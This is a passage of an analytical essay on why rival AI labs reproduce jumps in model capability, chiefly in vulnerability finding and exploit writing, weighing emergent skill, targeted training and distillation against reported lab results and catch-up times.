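Rivals could have caught up because similar training produces this skill regardless of the training tasks, because they chose to train for it, or because they trained on the output of models that already had it (distillation). Which jumps are likely to recur depends on which explanation is correct.

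Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise security tasks. Z.ai may not have trained the model to exploit them. The company lists "emergent cyber capability" in its model card and writes that the skill developed faster than it expected as training grew, with the largest gains in the later stages of exploitation. This resembles the most likely explanation for Mythos, in which training on defensive skills also improved the skills needed for attack.

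Moonshot has published something close to the experiment that would settle this question. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, it removed security material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, then compared the model with a similar version trained without this filtering. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the filtered model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, and the unfiltered one scored 90.5%.

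Removing the security material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, so training on it clearly mattered. The filtered model still solved most of the test and did better than its predecessor, which suggests that general training in programming accounts for much of the skill, although some security material may have slipped through the filter. The test was also nearly too easy for the unfiltered model, so it is a poor measure of the effect on the hardest exploits, which could be much larger.

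The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* adds that security tasks had entered Moonshot's training "naturally". A company can thus train a model in a skill unintentionally by collecting many programming tasks. Two laboratories that believe they have not targeted security might still get the same jump because their task collections overlap.

#### How much could be copying?

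In its Qwen3 report, Alibaba compared two ways of improving the same 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours. Distillation, in which the model learned from a larger Qwen model, raised the score from the same starting point to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU-hours. A laboratory that can copy an ability this way may therefore get it faster and with less computation than the laboratory that developed it.

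Copying can only partly explain the abilities of Mythos's rivals. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so other companies had little chance to collect its exploits, though they could have learned programming from other Claude models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be why Kimi K3 is weak at exploits. That would make sense if the models it learned from rarely showed this skill in public.

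Laboratories that avoid other models' output offer a cleaner test of whether copying causes the jumps. Microsoft AI (2026) says it pretrained its MAI-Thinking-1 model on 30 trillion tokens of human-written material, used no text generated by language models, and tried to remove any that had got into its sources. If models trained this way show the same jumps, copying in pretraining cannot be the cause. Ruling out copying entirely would also require their later training to be free of other models' answers.

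### Which jumps are likely to recur

Another laboratory's training is most likely to produce the same jump when a program can check success, the laboratory has or can build suitable tasks, and its model already succeeds occasionally. Competition mathematics met all these conditions in late 2024, and exploit writing met them by the spring of 2026. In both cases at least one rival caught up in about four months. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a similar delay for security skills in general. Recent open-weight models performed like closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

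These catch-up times do not mean that the ability would rise as abruptly within a rival's training run. A company that knows what to aim for can add intermediate problems and measure rare successes from the start, so it might see the ability improve steadily even though the first laboratory saw a sudden jump.

Side effects are less likely to recur in the same form. The effect of mathematics training on planning, for example, seems to depend on the base model and the mixture of problems, so another laboratory may see the opposite change. An untargeted ability is more likely to recur if it depends on skills that every laboratory trains heavily, as exploit writing depends on programming. If it came from an unusual pattern that one model learned in pretraining, like Qwen's use of code in mathematics, most other laboratories may never see it.

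A dangerous ability may be a concern even if only one other laboratory reproduces it. If each of five rivals independently had a 30% chance of doing so within a year, the probability that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. The probability would be lower if the laboratories tended to succeed or fail together, as they might if they all bought the same training tasks.
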